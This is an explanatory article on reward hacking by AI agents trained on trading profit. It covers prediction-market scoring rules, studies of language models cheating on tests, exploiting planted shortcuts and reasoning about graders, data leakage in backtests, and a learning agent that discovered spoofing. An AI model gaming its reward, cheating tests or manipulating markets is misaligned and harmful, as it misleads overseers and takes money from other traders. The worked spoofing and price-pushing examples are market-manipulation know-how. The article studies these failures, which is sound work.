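# What reward hacking looks like when AI agents are trained on trading profits

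## Prediction markets, trading profit and reward hacking

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone can read the price of a $1 contract as a probability, because a person who thinks the event has a 60% chance should be willing to pay up to 60 cents. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the example of a company that lets its staff bet on whether a product will launch on time. Managers, developers and assistants each know something different, and the price combines what they know into one estimate. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which such prices were more accurate than experts, polls and group consensus.

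The trader can also be a program. Developers can train a forecasting agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the reward is the agent's trading profit or loss, the developers can train it without already having the right probabilities. They hope the agent can make money only by knowing something that the price does not yet reflect. That hope has a mathematical basis, but only under certain conditions.

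### Contracts, order books and price impact

Most exchanges match trades from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the best bid for the launch contract is 48 cents, and sellers offer 100 contracts at 52 cents, 200 more at 55 and 500 more at 63. A developer who has seen the list of unfixed bugs puts the chance of an on-time launch at 60%. She buys the first 300 contracts for $162 and leaves the offer at 63 cents alone. She expects her contracts to pay $180, for a profit of $18.

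Her orders have also moved the market. The cheapest remaining offer is 63 cents, and traders who notice that somebody bought everything below it will probably raise their bids. Economists call the effect of a trader's own orders on the price "price impact". It lets everyone watching the market learn some of what she knows. It also costs her money, since she paid 52 cents for the first contract and 55 for the last.

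Her $18 comes from the sellers, which is a weakness of an order book without a subsidy. Sellers who understand that she may know more than they do should refuse to sell. Economists have proved a more extreme result. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, rational traders who start from the same beliefs and do not mind risk will not trade with each other at all, however different their private information. Each trader treats an offer as evidence against accepting it. Real markets escape this result because some people, called noise traders in the literature, trade for reasons unrelated to information, and informed traders profit at their expense. Even then, somebody who alone holds a piece of information earns most by trading on it gradually, so that the price reflects it slowly.

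### Scoring rules and the LMSR

A sponsor who wants the information can pay for it directly with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected payment for stating their true probability. The logarithmic rule pays b ln(qᵢ) if outcome i occurs, where qᵢ is the probability the forecaster stated for that outcome and the positive number b sets the size of the stakes.

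To see that the rule is proper, suppose an event has two outcomes and a forecaster believes that Yes has probability p. If she states q, her expected payment is b[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]. Its slope in q is b[p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)], which is positive below q = p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so her expected payment is highest only when she states p.

Paying every forecaster in this way would be expensive, because a hundred people with the same opinion would collect a hundred payments. The economist Robin Hanson solved the problem by having forecasters share one scoring rule in sequence. There is always a current estimate, r. Any trader may replace it with a new estimate, q, by agreeing to pay the score that r earns and to receive the score that q earns. If outcome i occurs, the trader's profit is therefore

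b ln(qᵢ) − b ln(rᵢ) = b ln(qᵢ/rᵢ).

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. It works as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, moving the price by a fixed formula. The payment owed on the old estimate does not depend on what the new trader reports, so honesty remains the best policy for someone who trades once. A trader who really believes q expects to earn

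b Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) = b D(q‖r),

where D(q‖r) is the relative entropy of q from r, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so a trader who agrees with the market has nothing to gain from moving it.

The sponsor covers the difference between what traders pay in and what they take out. Since each trader pays the previous trader's score, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sponsor's loss is b ln(final estimate/initial estimate), where both estimates are for the outcome that occurs. The final estimate cannot exceed 1, so if the market opens with equal probabilities on n outcomes, the initial estimate is 1/n and the loss cannot exceed b ln n, however many people trade.

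In this example, b = 100, amounts are in dollars, and a Yes/No market opens at 0.5. A trader believes the probability of Yes is 0.8. The table shows her results if she moves the price to 0.8, stops below 0.8 or goes above it.

| New price of Yes | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Expected profit at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |

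Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 means buying 138.6 Yes contracts for $91.6. The first contract costs about 50 cents and the last about 80, with an average of 66, so the formula includes price impact. The sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.3, and only if traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. If this trader is the only one and the answer is No, the sponsor makes $91.6.

The expected profit of $19.3 assumes that her belief is right. If p is the best probability that the available evidence allows, the average profit from moving the price from r to q is b[D(p‖r) − D(p‖q)], which is b times the distance by which the trade brought the price closer to p. If the evidence supported only 0.6, the move to 0.8 would lose about $8.5 on average. This identity is the best argument for a profit reward, because the agent's average profit measures how much it improved the price without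 the developers having to know p.

Profit is a noisy measure, though. In the example, a single bet either makes $47.0 or loses $91.6, with an expected profit of $19.3 and a standard deviation of about $55. An agent would have to place about eight independent bets like this before its expected total profit equaled the standard deviation of that total.

### When profit pays for honest information

Hanson's result covers traders who are indifferent to risk and who ignore how their trades might affect their later profits. An agent trained to maximise expected profit is roughly indifferent to risk. The rest of the argument depends on four conditions that the formulas above assume.

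- The agent trades once. It then has no use for other people's mistakes. An agent that returns to the market may profit from misleading the others first, and Chen and colleagues show that in some settings this tempts traders even under the LMSR.
- The agent cannot affect the event or its settlement, the step that decides what a contract pays. The proof that honesty is best holds p fixed while the trader chooses q. An agent that can make sure of a No could move the price of Yes from 0.5 to 0.01 and collect $68.3, nearly the whole subsidy, for an accurate forecast of its own interference.
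- The agent gains nothing outside the market. Someone who believes 0.5 and nevertheless moves the price to 0.8 loses $22.3 on average. If the false price is worth more than that elsewhere, to another holding or to a partner's account, the distortion pays.
- The agent brings information that others lack. When everyone has the same news, as Chen and colleagues note, the LMSR becomes a race to trade on it first. The winner collects the $19.3 for a correction that somebody else would have made a moment later.

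Any strategy that earns a trading agent money without informing anyone breaks at least one of these conditions. How hard they are to meet depends on the market. Few agents could influence a national election, but almost any agent worth training will trade more than once.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It arises because developers can seldom measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never completed the race. The proxy in that case was points. For a forecasting agent, the proxy is profit and the purpose is information quality, meaning how close the market's prices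 and the agent's own stated forecasts come to the best probabilities that the evidence allows.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as a hack if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. The paper notes that some writers use the term only for exploits that arise during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of a score, including by a finished model. The difference matters in trading because a language model that bluffs in a market without having been trained on profit is hacking only in the wider sense, and its behaviour is weak evidence about what a profit reward teaches.

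What developers intended can also be unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told it was being tested on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the same ambiguity arises in markets. A trading firm might be pleased with an agent that always reacts first to public news, while a sponsor who pays for information would learn nothing from that agent because the news is already public.

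How often current models hack their rewards varies widely with the model and the test. Gray Swan, a safety-testing firm, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's results as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

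A low rate of cheating in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of agents running an OpenAI model cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, and among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so the effect doesn't occur in every model. Still, rewarding an agent only for profit looks similar to telling it that any code passing the tests is accepted, because every dollar counts regardless of how the agent made it.

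*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes data-modelling tasks that are the closest of these tests to forecasting. Agents had to predict values in a table and could raise their public score through a planted shortcut, such as looking up an entity's earlier values instead of modelling it. The shortcut did not help on fresh data. The seven agents tested used it in 57.1% of runs, and an explicit warning against such methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In most of the hacked runs, the agents showed some awareness of the shortcut and submitted the result anyway.

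Reinforcement learning seems to contribute to reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that hacking rates rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. In one of their tests, a sales agent short of its quota on the last day of the quarter can reach it by logging a colleague's sale as its own.

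Reward hacking also makes a score less reliable as a measure of ability. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. Trading profit has the same problem, because two agents can earn the same amount when only one of them has forecast anything.

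Models now often reason in writing about how they are scored. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), 72% of the hacking episodes contained an explicit written rationale. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. Such reasoning became more common over the course of o3's reinforcement learning, and the released o3 still engaged in it in 58.3% of samples on one impossible coding task. It was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These counts miss any reasoning that a model does not write down.

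To get around that, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched its behaviour (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and an authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. Models taken from later in o3's reinforcement learning tended to write code more in the style attributed to the grader.

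Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering a grader. Simple trading programs can only hack in this way. A language model might also work out that profit is rewarded and look for new ways to make it, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from the tricks it learned in training.

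### The information at stake and the evidence about it

A profit-trained agent can damage two kinds of information: the public price, which outsiders rely on, and the agent's own forecast, which its operator may want to use elsewhere. Under the LMSR, an honest agent that trades once leaves the price equal to its forecast. In other cases, one can be accurate while the other is wrong or missing. An agent may have an excellent private estimate and push the price away from it, or it may make the price accurate by copying public news into it and have no forecast of its own. Profit doesn't directly reward the accuracy of either the price or the forecast, and training never scores the probabilities that an operator might ask the agent for.

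Evidence about what such agents do comes from three sources. The first is learning agents trained in simulated markets. These agents typically start with no knowledge of trading, so any trick they learn comes from the reward, though the trick may be easier in the simulation than in a real market. The second is experiments on language models, either prompted or trained. A language model's pretraining text already describes market manipulation, and a prompt can also suggest it, so a single dishonest run is weak evidence about the effect of training on profit. The third is cases of people manipulating real markets. These show which strategies have worked against real opponents and rules, but not whether training would find them.

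## What agents learn from recorded market prices

Most forecasting models learn from questions that have already resolved. Developers take an old question from a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, pick a date before anyone knew the answer, and give the model only information from before that date. The model outputs a probability or places a bet. The training program then looks up what happened and computes a reward.

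In replay training, the agent learns from recorded prices that do not react to its actions. In live training, it trades in a real or simulated market that responds to its orders. Replay is much faster because nobody has to wait months for results. It also changes which tricks can earn a profit.

### What three recent studies rewarded

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p, and the reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The squared error, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. In a second round, Turtel and colleagues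 added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass it would already have learned the answers.

Turtel and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,265 later questions. The best one had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the Polymarket price 0.151, so the best trained model forecast better than o1 but worse than the market. The researchers then simulated a one-share bet on every question, buying Yes when the model's probability was above the last quoted price and No when it was below, and paying one cent more than the quote. The best forecaster made $52 on $433 staked, another trained model made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. If the prices were right and the bets independent, the standard deviation of the total profit would be at most about $17. Luck is therefore an unlikely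 explanation for the $52 profit, but it may well explain the $13 lead over o1.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could run up to three web searches per question and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is its forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Three filters kept later information out of the search results. A blocklist excluded prediction-market sites, a date filter dropped later pages and deleted lines containing later facts, and a Claude Haiku model checked what remained. Afifi and colleagues also hid the market price, because every model that could see it moved toward the market's estimate without reliably beating it.

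On 265 held-out questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both. Training did clearly improve calibration. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

In the third study, *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), Guo, Huang and colleagues built a sandbox in which a model looks up prices, indicators and news available on a given date, then predicts a stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. A forecast in the right direction scores higher the closer it is to the size of the actual move, so predicting +3% before a 5% rise scores about 75 out of 100. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 27.4 to 54.7, above every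 frontier model in the comparison.

However, Guo and colleagues chose the test tasks based on their outcomes, keeping those where the evidence at the time supported what then happened. On all 412 candidate tasks from the last test period, the 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2. A smaller trained model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 scored by a simple rule that extrapolates recent price movements.

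None of these three studies rewarded profit. Turtel's and Afifi's teams rewarded accurate probability forecasts, and Guo and colleagues rewarded accurate return forecasts. Under Guo's score, a perfect forecast of a 0.1% move receives the same reward as a perfect forecast of a 10% move, although a trader could make far more money from the larger move. Guo's study also did not measure portfolio returns after trading costs.

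Other projects come closer to a profit reward. *Alpha-R1* (2025) describes a language model whose reward includes return above a benchmark, computed with a formula fitted to historical data. The reward in *Trading-R1* (2025) depends on the structure of the model's written argument, its evidence and its decision. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions that are still open during training, so the model cannot look up the answers, but a judge model sets the reward by applying a rubric. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) does train small language models on trading profit, but in a simulated market.

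As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a language model on the profit from its own live trades. A trading firm that had done so would have little reason to publish. The case against a profit reward therefore relies on arithmetic and on experiments with similar rewards.

### Why profit asks for less than a probability

Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents and the agent may buy one share. An agent that believes 0.61 buys it, and so does an agent that believes 0.99. Both gain 40 cents if the event happens and lose 60 cents if it does not. A profit reward gives training no reason to prefer one belief over the other, while a Brier reward separates them:

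| Agent's belief | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Brier reward if Yes | Brier reward if No |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.152 | −0.372 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.040 | −0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.0001 | −0.980 |

Letting a risk-neutral agent choose its stake does not help. If the agent believes the probability is p, it expects to earn n(p − 0.60) from n shares bought at 0.60. This grows with n whenever p is above 0.60, so the agent buys as many shares as the rules allow, whether p is 0.61 or 0.99. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses this kind of betting rule in its forecasting benchmark. Each forecast gets one dollar per market, all of which goes on the side with the higher expected return.

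Under the LMSR, the agent's purchases would raise the price until it matched the agent's probability estimate, and the agent would then stop buying. A recorded price stays at 60 cents however much the agent buys, so training on recorded prices removes the mechanism that tied profit to a probability. The agent only has to learn whether the price is too high or too low.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected profit on s shares as s(p* − q), minus the cost of price impact, where q is the price and p* is the true probability. The forecaster's estimate affects profit only through s. In one example, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster's estimate is 0.9. The estimate is three times as far from the truth as the price is, but it still leads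 the forecaster to pay 50 cents for shares worth 60 cents on average.

Turtel's model seems to have profited in a similar way. Nearly all its simulated profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. It did no better than chance when prices strongly favored one outcome.

Better forecasts can also lose money. In another of Gu's examples, a forecaster is more accurate than the market on an event with three outcomes, but loses 28 cents per dollar on average when it sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, a standard formula that treats the forecast as the truth. Gu and colleagues also mention a leaderboard that converts AI forecasts into trades, on which every agent lost money although several had better accuracy scores than the market. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a replay that kept the same forecaster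 and changed only the selection of bets, their sizes and the risk limits. The results improved materially, though the sample was modest. An agent rewarded for profit could improve in the same way without becoming a better forecaster.

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) describe the converse case in *The Losing Winner*, where a model rewarded for accuracy traded worse. They trained a small language model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as bullish, bearish or flat, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model was much more accurate than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. The reward did not depend on the size of price moves. A trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall. Jang and colleagues call this both reward hacking and objective mismatch. The second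 name fits better, since nothing suggests that the model found a loophole. The study covers only one small model and one asset.

Profit is an even noisier signal when the agent's edge is small. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true probability is 0.65, buying a share earns 5 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 48 cents. The agent needs about 90 independent bets like this before its expected total profit equals one standard deviation of that total, and about 360 before it equals two. If the price is already right, both sides of the bet earn zero on average before fees, and the agent learns nothing from profit however many times it bets. With a Brier reward, it would still learn to answer 0.60.

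Noise can also make a scoring rule fail. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Models scored against the number itself answered about 75% of the problems correctly, while models scored against a simulated coin flip with that chance answered about 65% correctly, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for formatting its answer properly. On real forecasting questions with known outcomes, Levy's models ended up answering 50% to everything.

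In a note from October 2026, Levy says that these results are weakened by a step in the training algorithm that has since been shown to harm calibration. Turtel's team removed that step, and their model did learn from outcomes. Levy had more success training on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes, but a model that learns to reproduce the market price provides no basis for a trade.

### Information from the future

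An agent can earn the most from a recording by finding out how it ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily the ending gets in:

- Date limits on web searches are unreliable. Publishers update old pages, and search engines rank old pages using what they learned later. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, an association that dates from 2021.
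- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a developer in 2025 picks the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by a certain date.
- Training on one question can give away another. A model that has just learned who won an election also knows something about who won the primaries.

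Even a faint leak is valuable. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way toward the outcome. Suppose an event happened and a model without the leak had given it a probability of 0.40, for a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that closes half the distance moves the forecast to 0.70 and improves the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the gain from knowing the answer.

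The same leak helps even more when the reward is profit. If the price was 0.60, the honest agent bought No and lost 40 cents. The agent with half the leak bought Yes and gained 40 cents, as much as an agent that knew the answer. On a one-share bet, the agent earns the full profit as long as the leak moves its belief past the price. Zhang and Stadie also show that, in their model, leaks inflate scores most on outcomes that surprised the crowd, which are the outcomes where betting against the market pays best.

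It is hard to say how common such leaks are. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar comparison to five flagship models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still looked contaminated, because models know more about the period close to their cutoff. Better estimators detected one clear sign of leakage in frontier models and no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious under the simple comparison. Leakage is therefore not inevitable, but a developer cannot rule it out from the scores alone.

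Filters reduce the problem, but developers have not always applied them to the training data, which determines the reward. Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 flag questions whose headlines gave away later events, and excluded those questions from the test set. They describe no such check for the training questions. Excluding the flagged questions protects the published result, but if the training questions were not filtered, the model could still learn that headlines sometimes contain the answer. Guo and colleagues gave a teacher model the real outcomes to help it write demonstrations for their forecaster, then had to discard 512 of the 4,420 demonstrations (11.6%) because they contained future information.

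Afifi's filters also worked during training. In one transcript that Afifi and colleagues published, the filter rejected two pages, and the agent reminded itself to keep "outcome words" out of its searches. An agent with enough to gain might instead learn which searches get past the filter, although they don't report this happening.

### Impossible trades and lucky ones

A recording shows the prices other people traded at, but not whether anyone would have traded with the agent. The developer in the product-launch example could expect to make only $18, because few contracts were for sale below her estimate of 60%. In a replay that fills any order at the last price, she could buy 1,000 contracts at 52 cents and expect to make $80.

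Old quotes cause a similar problem. If good news breaks overnight in a quiet market, the last recorded price may still be yesterday's, and a replay may let the agent buy at that price after reading the news. An agent rewarded for profit would learn to look for these outdated prices. Its record would look like excellent forecasting, even though nobody in the real market would have sold it the shares at the old price.

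Turtel's simulated profit of $52 comes to about 4 cents per share, so another 4 cents of cost per share would have wiped it out. The simulation charged one cent above the last quote. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models traded with real money, reports that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is often 2 to 5 cents. It also found that live orders frequently failed because nobody would take the other side, while simulated orders always went through. Turtel's model was trained on the Brier score, so it was not rewarded for exploiting the generous fills, but a model trained on the simulated profit would have been.

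Luck is harder to remove because history happened only once. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2024 answering many questions that depend on the coming US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, but a gambler who assumes the same winner in every answer has about an even chance of an outstanding score. If developers test many models and keep the best, they will tend to keep a gambler who guessed right. Training on a single period has a similar effect, because all the bets that depended on the actual winner earn rewards together, and the agent may learn to favour that side in general. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that yes/no questions make it easy to earn a reward without sound reasoning.

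Testing on several separate periods helps, provided that the forecasting dates change too. Otherwise the same election decides all of them.

### Why a recording cannot teach manipulation

Let qₜ be the recorded price at time t, xₜ the number of shares the agent buys then (negative if it sells), and y the final value of a share. The agent's profit, before fees, is

Σ xₜ(y − qₜ).

In a recording, the agent's orders affect neither the prices nor the outcome, so a losing order can never make another order more profitable, as manipulation requires. For example, a manipulator might buy heavily to push a price from 50 to 60 cents, accepting a worse price now in the hope that others will follow and pay 65. In a replay, the next price is whatever it was that day, and nobody follows the purchase. A fake order that the agent cancels before it trades also earns nothing.

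Replay training thus gives an agent no reward for misleading other traders. Since y is fixed too, the agent gets no reward for interfering with the event or with how the contract settles. But some developers may add a formula for price impact to make a recording more realistic, and an agent could then learn to exploit the formula. Replay training also doesn't erase what a language model has already learned about manipulation.

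### Live trading in Prediction Arena

Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading for profit as the final test of a forecasting system. An outcome that has not happened cannot leak, and an order goes through only if somebody accepts it. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues ran such a test, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and a summary of its past wins and losses. It could search the web and trade, with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers did not train the models on the results. From February 9, the models also had real money to trade on Polymarket.

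| Model | Return on Kalshi | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% (no trades) |

All six models lost money on Kalshi. GLM-4.7 lost the least, although fewer than a third of its settled positions made money. Grok 4.20 made money on a far larger share of its positions but lost more overall. A contract bought at 20 cents should usually lose, so the share of winning positions doesn't measure accuracy. Still, the mismatch is another reason not to judge forecasting skill by account balance. Weather markets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so the Kalshi results also come largely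 from one subject.

Losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. The models chose their own markets there, and most of them traded much less. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had chosen well or the prices were more favorable.

Grok 4.20's results also show that a winning streak can be misleading. On February 6 its Kalshi account was up 15.5% after 17 consecutive days of correct predictions. On February 11 it lost 9% in under six hours, when several related positions settled against it at once. A developer who picked the best trader on February 6 would have chosen Grok 4.20, which finished the trial down 20%.

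These models are now several releases old, so their losses are weak evidence of what current ones would earn. The trading rule can also affect returns. Gu and colleagues ran an AI forecaster on Kalshi for a month with real money, using a formula that bets more when the forecast is further from the price, and the forecaster made a profit.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) studied a much larger group, including 3,505 user-funded accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Settings such as a risk slider affected the agents' behaviour more than their written strategies did. Frontier models given the same 416 recorded situations did not differ significantly in the quality of their decisions. An agent's profit may therefore depend more on its operator's settings than on which model makes the forecasts.

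*Prediction Arena* used real markets, but Zhang and colleagues limited each position to 15% of the account and considered the positions too small to move prices materially. The models were therefore trading in almost the same conditions as with recorded prices, which don't respond to trades, so the study doesn't test manipulation.

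## False orders and price pushing

The language models in *Prediction Arena* traded too little to move prices. An agent that trades larger amounts moves the price, and other traders react. This price impact costs an honest trader money, but a manipulator can profit from it.

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Price pushing means actually buying, waiting for others to follow the rise, and selling to them at the higher price. Both also work in reverse, starting on the sell side. Neither requires knowledge of the event.

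### How a false price earns money

Suppose an agent owns 100 launch contracts and the highest bid is 48 cents. The agent places a large buy order that it plans to cancel. Some traders will take the order as a sign that somebody knows good news, and they may raise their own bids to 51 cents. If they do, the agent sells to them, cancels the order, and makes an extra $3 at their expense.

The false order costs the agent almost nothing unless somebody trades against it, which would leave the agent with unwanted contracts. Spoofing also needs an order book. An automated market maker such as the LMSR completes every trade immediately, so it has no waiting orders to cancel.

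Pushing a price puts real money at risk. Suppose the earlier LMSR market, with b = 100, opens at a price of 0.5, which is also the right probability. An agent buys 138.6 Yes contracts for $91.6, which moves the price to 0.8. Later it sells until the price is back at 0.5. If nobody else has traded in between, it gets back the full $91.6, because the formula sets the same dollar amount for moving the price up as for moving it back down.

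Pushing the price is profitable only if other traders put more money into following the push than into opposing it. If they follow the agent and raise the price to 0.85, the agent makes $11.4 on average by selling more Yes than it owns, which amounts to buying No. That profit comes entirely from the followers, who paid 80 to 85 cents for contracts worth 50 cents. If other traders instead sell until the price is 0.6, the agent loses $20.3 on average to them.

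Both strategies depend on trading more than once and on a reward that credits early actions for later results, since a false order earns nothing by itself and a price push starts with overpriced purchases. If an agent were myopic, meaning it was credited only with the direct result of its present action, training would not reinforce either strategy.

### Whether agents discover spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading*, by Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), presents an early model of a spoofing agent. A trader moves through a small grid whose cells represent levels of portfolio growth. One cell is blocked because too few people are trading, and a manipulative action can shift the block. When honest and manipulative moves had equal costs, spoofing was an optimal action in most positions, often tied with an honest one. From one position, spoofing reached the goal in two steps instead of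 the four needed by the honest route. When the researchers raised the cost of manipulation from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective, since spoofing was still optimal in some positions even when it succeeded only one time in ten.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues say they chose a grid in which manipulation could be optimal. Their program also calculated the best strategy from the full rules of the grid, so it did not have to discover anything. The model helps show how a fine changes the calculation, but it is weak evidence that a learning agent would find spoofing in a market.

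Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested this with a learning agent in a simulated stock exchange. The exchange had 1,010 other traders:

- 500 random traders placed bids and offers scattered around private valuations.
- 500 value traders bought when the price was below their own estimate and sold when it was above.
- 10 book readers predicted short-term price moves from the balance of orders in the book. Only these traders could fall for a false order directly.

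Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it, along with an honest version, for 1,160 simulated market days. The spoofer profited, and the traders that read the order book lost money. The random and value traders did slightly better than before, which Byrd suggests is because the book readers could no longer exploit them.

These runs also provided training examples for a spoofing detector, a neural network that reads a trader's last 20 order actions and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The final version uses only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. Buying stock, showing several bids, selling the stock and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, while the same actions in a different sequence may not. The detector made 37 mistakes on the held-out fifth of the data, about 522,000 sequences.

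Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with an agent that learned by Q-learning. This method estimates, for every action a in every situation s, the total reward the agent can expect:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

R is the immediate reward, P is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts later rewards. The second term can credit a false bid with the profit from a later sale.

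The agent's reward was the dollar gain or loss when it sold its stock, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. Up to seven yes/no facts described its situation, such as whether it owned stock, whether it had open orders and whether a sale would meet its profit target. None gave it private information about the stock's value. It had to trade a fixed quantity, so it could not raise its profit by buying more.

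A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell immediately or wait. After ten days of training, it earned an average of $405 a day over the next ten days, across ten repetitions, and lost money on only 5% of days. The detector's output was practically zero.

The unrestricted agent could also place bids slightly below the market price, refresh them and cancel them. Its daily profit depended heavily on the size of the bids, ranging from $23,644 at 750 shares to $120,997 at 1,500. At 2,500 shares, it earned $61,764. The detector's output averaged 0.755 across all sizes. Nobody had shown the agent how to spoof or rewarded it for spoofing, so this is good evidence that a profit reward can be enough to teach spoofing.

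The restricted agent could neither cancel orders nor place waiting bids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling. Honest use of waiting bids might account for some of the difference, but the high detector output and the book readers' losses suggest that spoofing accounts for most of it.

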